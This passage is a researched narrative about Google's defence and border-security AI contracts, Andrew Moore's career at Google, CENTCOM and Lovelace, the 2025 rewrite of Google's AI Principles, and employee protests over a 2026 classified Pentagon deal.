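Moore mentioned two other projects only briefly. One used AI to detect cancer in medical images, and the other helped build simulators for training Air Force pilots. In 2018, Google had named veterans' healthcare and military training as acceptable fields. Pilot training is closer to the limit of what the AI Principles allow, because some of those pilots will drop bombs, but a simulator contributes only very indirectly to any injury.

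### The border contract

A contract with US Customs and Border Protection was harder to reconcile with the principles. In August 2020 the agency accepted a proposal to use Google Cloud for its innovation team. Tech Inquiry, a research group founded by the former Google scientist Jack Poulson, obtained documents about the contract through a freedom of information request, and The Intercept reported on them.

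Under the statement of work, the team would use Google Cloud for language processing, translation, an "Andril [sic] image camera" and "any other future looking project". CBP confirmed that "Andril" meant Anduril, a defence company that ran surveillance towers along the Mexican border. Anduril's software automatically picked out people and vehicles approaching the border and sent their locations to agents.

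The documents do not explain what Google's technology would do with Anduril's cameras. The Intercept pointed out that Google sold image recognition that could detect people and objects, which would suit such a system. It is reasonable to suspect that CBP used Google's AI to find migrants, but this evidence does not show that it did.

Google declined to comment at first. After employees asked about the contract, Google Cloud's chief executive told them that CBP had confirmed it would not use the technology for immigration enforcement at the border, including a "virtual wall". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Contracts suggest Google AI technology may be used for virtual border wall* (2020) summarised this reply and noted that some activists wanted a full investigation. The reply relied on CBP's word and is hard to reconcile with the mention of Anduril, unless the innovation team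 only meant to test the camera or dropped the idea.

Google Cloud's deal review committee, Lemonaid, probably never reviewed the deal. By September 2020 the committee focused on custom work and unusual uses, and the products named in the documents were standard. CBP also bought them through a reseller, Thundercat Technology, so Google may have known less about the agency's plans than it would have in a direct sale.

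Google can still know how its technology is used when it sells through a reseller. It had worked on Maven through a contractor too, but its own engineers were building that product, whereas CBP's staff could use a standard service to build their own. A reviewer would have had good reason to call this an unusual use and examine it if they knew about the surveillance towers, but not if they saw only an order for cloud services. Google has not said whether anyone reviewed the deal.

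More than 1,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2019 asking the company not to supply border and immigration agencies. Whittaker asked what being "subject to" the AI Principles could mean when neither workers nor the public could see who made the decisions. Her complaint has some force even if CBP kept its word, because employees learned of the contract from the press.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, before Google signed, some of its staff had feared the services could contribute to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google had also consulted BSR, the non-profit that assessed its celebrity recognition service. BSR recommended holding back machine learning and AI tools,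 according to internal documents that The Intercept described in May 2025, but Google signed a contract that included them.

The same documents showed that Google expected to see very little of how Israel would use the services. Google has said that its terms of use apply to Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Such terms are hard to enforce when the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. Google could at least ask for an assurance about the small CBP contract, but Nimbus was a multi-year commitment to a national government, which Google made after being advised of the risks.

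### Moore's Senate testimony

On 3 May 2022 Moore testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, alongside Horvitz and Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University. Senator Joe Manchin asked how the United States ranked in AI. Moore replied, "We are ahead. We are losing ground," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022). Lohn agreed that the United States was ahead and that China was gaining.

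Moore argued for AI in cyber defence mainly because of its speed. Protecting a large network means checking for millions of known attacks every second, which people cannot do. Software can also learn to recognise new kinds of attack as they appear, and can detect when an employee with legitimate access starts behaving strangely. In his written statement, Moore said AI could let 5,000 people do the work of 50,000. At the hearing, he predicted that one person would eventually do the work that 10,000 people did in 2022, although the military would still need "quite an army of humans". He offered no evidence for either ratio.

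The threat was also partly a forecast, since Lohn and Horvitz both said there was little evidence so far of attackers using advanced AI. Moore said a related danger, attempts to "poison" AI systems by corrupting what they learn from, was no longer science fiction and that he had dealt with it at Google.

He also wanted the Pentagon to join up its data. In his written statement, he asked senators to imagine three databases that track shipping containers, list their contents, and analyse the materials in each product. An AI system with access to all three might detect that products containing the same metal alloy were heading for one country through different ports, a pattern that no single database would reveal. The same method works on people, but Moore did not discuss what limits that use would need.

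His third concern was how slowly the government put AI to use. At Google, he wrote, engineers had to have a patch in place within 24 hours of discovering a threat and a permanent solution within two weeks. His "nightmare" was that the government would respond to a new attack by starting a procurement process to find a contractor. He wanted people in the armed forces who could build a defence themselves, using tools that companies had already made.

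Moore thought the obstacles were largely organisational. Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon’s AI efforts* (2022) reported his support for the Pentagon's new chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, formerly of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Moore worried that Martell would not get enough backing to change how the department worked. "You cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems," he said.

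Much of this was sensible advice, and Google also stood to profit from it. Moore promoted his division's AI tools in the written statement and told senators that the Pentagon should build its systems "not on my cloud, necessarily, but on a secure cloud". Horvitz, whose company also sold cloud services, likewise recommended moving to the cloud. Their argument had merit, since old computers with different operating systems are hard to keep patched, but both witnesses worked for likely sellers.

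Moore did not mention the AI Principles, or any limit on weapons, in his written statement or at the hearing. This was mostly because the senators had asked about cybersecurity, his recommendations were defensive, and nobody asked him what Google would refuse to build. The omission does not show that he had stopped caring about the principles.

There were still openings to raise the AI Principles. Manchin introduced the topic as both "offensive and defensive operations" and talked about using AI to find weaknesses in enemy networks. Horvitz spoke about bias, civil liberties and human rights when a senator asked about work with allies. Moore also said he was "extremely supportive" of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to share information across all the armed services. The plan reaches well beyond cybersecurity and is meant to help commanders act faster, including when choosing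 targets. A supplier with a rule against directly facilitating injury would therefore eventually have to decide which parts it could work on.

### The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability

When Moore testified, Google was competing for a place in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon's cloud computing programme. JWCC replaced JEDI, which had interested Google's sales team during Maven. Google had dropped out of the JEDI bidding in October 2018, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the AI Principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

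The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and later invited Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to bid for its replacement. On 7 December 2022, all four won places. The programme is worth up to $9 billion across the four companies, which compete for individual orders, so the award did not guarantee Google any particular share.

JWCC removed part of Google's earlier difficulty because Google could choose which orders to pursue, whereas JEDI would have given one company the whole contract. Google had also gained more security certifications since 2018. The AI Principles had not changed, but they had never restricted ordinary storage or computing. Moore left Google the following month.

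## Moore at Central Command and Google's new rules on military AI, 2023–2026

Moore left Google in January 2023, a month after the company won its place in the JWCC. On 19 April, CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023) announced that he would be the command's first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. No other regional command had hired a technology executive for such a role, according to Al-Monitor.

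Moore had approached CENTCOM himself. Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* (2023) explains that the command wanted more technical talent but had not advertised for an AI adviser. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore (no relation), planned to take him to the Middle East within a couple of months to see the problems firsthand. Andrew Moore would also help fit CENTCOM's work into Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the information-sharing plan he had supported before the Senate.

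One critic was surprised only that the military had hired Moore directly. Climateer Invest's *On the former head of Google Cloud AI joining U.S. Central Command* (2023) reposted an article from the newsletter All-Source Intelligence Fusion that listed Moore's earlier ties to government. While he was running Google Cloud AI and sitting on the NSCAI, Google reportedly won one of five places on a CIA cloud programme worth tens of billions of dollars. The timing does not show that his seat on the commission helped Google win.

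### Moore's reasons for joining

Moore said he had left Google to find missions where he could have a big impact. In an interview for Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google*, he recalled building software to catch money launderers, who soon found a way round each new detection method his team developed. He expected opponents in the Middle East to adapt in the same way, and wanted the people using a tool to be able to fix it "within hours" instead of waiting three months for a vendor's next release.

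He had made the same complaint about slow procurement to senators in 2022, but it is harder to reconcile with his views on ethics. At Google he had argued that careful human review was the best safeguard against harmful AI, and Google Cloud's deal committee once spent weeks on a single lending proposal. If operators can change their own software in an afternoon, someone has to decide which changes still need a review. Moore did not discuss this in the interview.

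Several Middle Eastern countries were already experimenting with AI, and Moore thought the United States could show them uses that were worthwhile and consistent with democratic values. Those uses would contrast with the way China uses the technology.

Moore praised Project Maven as "a dramatic step forward" because it gave power to "people close to the actual mission". Defense One also reported, citing Moore, that he had done some work on the programme. Neither the article nor any other known source dates or describes this work. He could have done it at Google in early 2019, before the Maven contract ended, or outside the company before or after his time there. If he did it at Google, that would seem to conflict with his remark to the BBC that Maven was "before my time", although the BBC had asked him about the decision to withdraw, not the work itself.

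### Suspicious ships and human decisions

Andrew Moore and Schuyler Moore told Fox News that they wanted to use AI, for example, to find illegal weapons shipments around Iran. Software would first learn what normal shipping looks like in the region, then flag vessels that behave differently. Image recognition would sort through pictures and video of those vessels, some from unmanned boats, and pass its findings to an officer. Schuyler Moore said this could cut many hours of an analyst's work to 45 minutes.

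Unusual ships often carry nothing illegal. Suppose 20 of 10,000 ships are carrying illegal weapons, and the software flags all 20 along with 1 per cent of the others. The officer receives about 120 alerts, and roughly 100 of them are false. Checking 120 ships is still far better than searching 10,000, but an officer who treated an alert as proof would usually be wrong.

Both advisers said people would make the final decisions. Moore added that he had "never once heard" anyone in the US military suggest that creating autonomous weapons would be a good idea. The claim is surprising from a former member of the NSCAI, which had accepted such weapons under certain conditions. He may have meant only weapons that kill without any human authorisation.

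In June 2023 Moore discussed generative AI and military innovation on a podcast, SCSP's *Episode 14* (2023). A later, undated release from CENTCOM still listed him as an adviser. It is unclear whether the role has ended.

### Lovelace

Moore had already founded Lovelace AI when CENTCOM hired him. Built In Charlotte's profile of the company, *Lovelace AI*, advertises "Carefully-designed Artificial Intelligence for National Security" and describes the company's purpose as human safety in conflict, disasters and counter-terrorism. One of his co-founders, Brendan Dunne, is a retired Army officer who had worked in analytics at US Special Operations Command.

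The company came out of stealth on 28 April 2026 with a product for investigating huge amounts of scattered evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lovelace targets contextual AI engine at mission-critical use cases* (2026) reported that its software was taking in about a billion facts a week from some 20 public sources, including news, social media, shipping records and satellite images. The software links these facts in a knowledge graph, a network that records how people, companies and other things are connected. When an AI agent investigates a question, a "context engine" gives it the relevant parts of the graph, with citations. Moore said this required processing about a thousandth as much text as other methods.

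The software must recognise when two records refer to the same person or company. If it merges two men with the same name, an investigator may see one man's shipments under the other's name. In a press release, Lovelace (2026) put its "entity accuracy" at over 99.5 per cent without explaining how it had measured this. An error rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 50,000 mistakes in a graph of ten million entities. The citations matter because they let a person check the evidence behind a conclusion for such mistakes.

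Moore has described his aim in similar words for years. When he joined CENTCOM, his LinkedIn profile said he wanted to release advanced technology in a way that "unambiguously improves things", according to DefenseScoop's *US Central Command recruits former Google Cloud leader and AI expert*. In Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Love Lace*, he said he wanted to show "where AI is unambiguously useful", and his examples included flood response, financial crime and better intelligence for soldiers. A Lovelace job advertisement says he has made human rights impact assessments a top priority when designing AI systems.

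Some of the company's proposed uses are more contentious than flood response. In slides for a defence conference, Lovelace (2024) listed "Intelligence Analysis & Targeting" among the military operations its AI could support. Google's 2018 weapons clause might well have excluded targeting software, even if a person approved every strike. Moore has always held that a human should make the decision, and the slide is compatible with that position.

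His two roles created a conflict of interest, because he was advising CENTCOM on which AI to adopt while running Lovelace, which sold AI for national security. It is not publicly known whether CENTCOM bought anything from Lovelace or what rules it set for him.

In August 2026 Lovelace (2026) announced an advisory board with an initial focus on finance and defence. Its members include H.R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security adviser, and Diane Greene, who told staff when she was head of Google Cloud that Google would not renew its Maven contract. Since leaving Google, Moore has made no known public comment on its decisions about military AI.

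### The February 2025 revision

Google rewrote its AI Principles on 4 February 2025 and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The exclusions of weapons and of surveillance that violates international norms disappeared completely. The other two exclusions survived in a weaker form:

- In 2018 Google said it would not pursue AI likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It now applies a similar test to all its AI, which should have likely benefits that "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".
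- In 2018 it ruled out technologies with a purpose that contravened international law and human rights. It now promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with those principles.

The old rules required reviewers to reject any product they judged to be a weapon, whatever its benefits, while the 2025 rules let them weigh the injuries it may cause against the security it may provide. The old weapons clause left plenty of room for argument about software like Maven's, but it clearly excluded autonomous guns, which the 2025 text does not clearly exclude.

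James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead in developing it. They also said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

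Hassabis had once taken a much firmer line. DeepMind had accepted Google's takeover in 2014 on condition that its technology would not serve military purposes, and in 2018 he signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In a later interview he said that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values might not win, but also that "Nothing's changed about our principles," because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. That is inaccurate, because weighing was only one part of the 2018 document, which excluded weapons whatever the balance of benefits and harms.

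Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. Someone who accepts Hassabis's view of the world could still object to the revision, since a company can help democracies defend themselves while refusing particular uses of its technology.

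### Cameras on the border

In 2020 Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told employees that the company was not working on immigration enforcement at the southern border. Five years later, The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* described a plan by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to add machine learning to 50 older surveillance towers in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras. The system would detect people and vehicles approaching the border without anyone having to watch the screens.

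IBM and a smaller company, Equitus, would supply the recognition software, and Google's cloud would host the Equitus tool. The project would begin with 100 simultaneous video streams. The software would send selected frames and descriptions of their contents to CBP's Google Cloud account for storage.

Jim Kelly, an executive at Google's public sector business, replied that Google Cloud was "not on the contract" and that customers could buy its standard computing and storage much as they might use a mobile network. The Intercept called the comparison misleading because CBP would depend on a constant connection to Google's servers that Google could cut off.

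Google did not need the 2025 revision to take part. The 2018 exclusions did not cover ordinary storage, and Google could have argued that hosting the Equitus tool was ordinary computing too. The plan is hard to reconcile with Kurian's assurance, which was broader than the principles.

### The agreement on classified work

In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI agreements worth up to $200 million each with several companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters. Early in 2026 it began insisting that the companies allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. During that dispute, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of technology, said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the new terms, according to SecurityWeek.

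The New York Times reported in March that some officials remembered the Maven protests and still worried that Google might pull out again.

Google signed its classified AI deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, a source told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). A Google spokesperson said the company had amended an existing contract and would give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's own software use them. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). These networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

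The full contract is secret, and most of what the public knows about its terms comes from an anonymous source quoted by the news site The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the central term, which allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the AI also "should not" power autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

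The limits appear weak. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses an expectation, while "shall not" imposes a duty. The reported wording does not define "appropriate" oversight, and the surveillance limit covers only domestic surveillance. The terms would probably allow an officer to ask the model to rank buildings for attack and then approve the list, and they would certainly allow Maven's original task of labelling objects in drone footage.

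Google said in a statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). In July it appointed Amina Al Sherif as field chief technology officer for AI and defence. According to Jamison's *Google Names Amina Al Sherif Field CTO for AI & Defense* (2026), part of the job is to connect DeepMind's research with military uses.

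### Protests and resignations

Staff began organising against such a deal two months before Google signed it. In late February about 250 employees, mostly at DeepMind, petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any agreement that crossed "red lines" on weapons and surveillance. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

One DeepMind research scientist drafted 25 pages of alternative terms. The draft would have required human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor to check compliance. It would also have barred the military from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. According to the scientist, Hassabis referred the draft to senior policy staff, who gave no assessment before Google signed. The scientist resigned.

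*Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, in The Next Web, reported that news of the deal came out hours after more than 560 employees published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work. The letter eventually had more than 600 signatures. Miller (2026) reported in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Kent Walker, who had explained the withdrawal from Maven in 2019, defended the new contract to staff.

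The 2018 letter attracted more than 4,000 signatures, but it circulated for weeks while Google was deciding whether to renew a small contract. In 2026 the employees had much less time. Some of Google's competitors had also already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google had seen what happened to Anthropic for refusing them. These pressures may explain the different outcome better than the number of signatures does.

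Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, calling the decision "unavoidable". In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, had left. The BBC spoke to several others who had left DeepMind or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

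Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that her environmental work had been "building the nice face of the devil". Breese reports that the Nimbus contract prevents the companies from shutting down services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Under such a term, Google could not cut off the Israeli military for misuse. Breese also credits Liguori with helping to make Google back down from gagging former staff.

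### Google's ethics reviews in 2026

It is unclear whether Iced Tea and Lemonaid, the Google Cloud committees that Kahn described in January 2022, still exist or what they now cover. Google still conducts some kind of ethics review. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among those selected. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

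The reviewers in that case knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. Under the April agreement, the military can use Google's models in new ways on classified networks without submitting a proposal for each. A committee could review the agreement as a whole, but it would struggle to judge uses that Google may never hear about.
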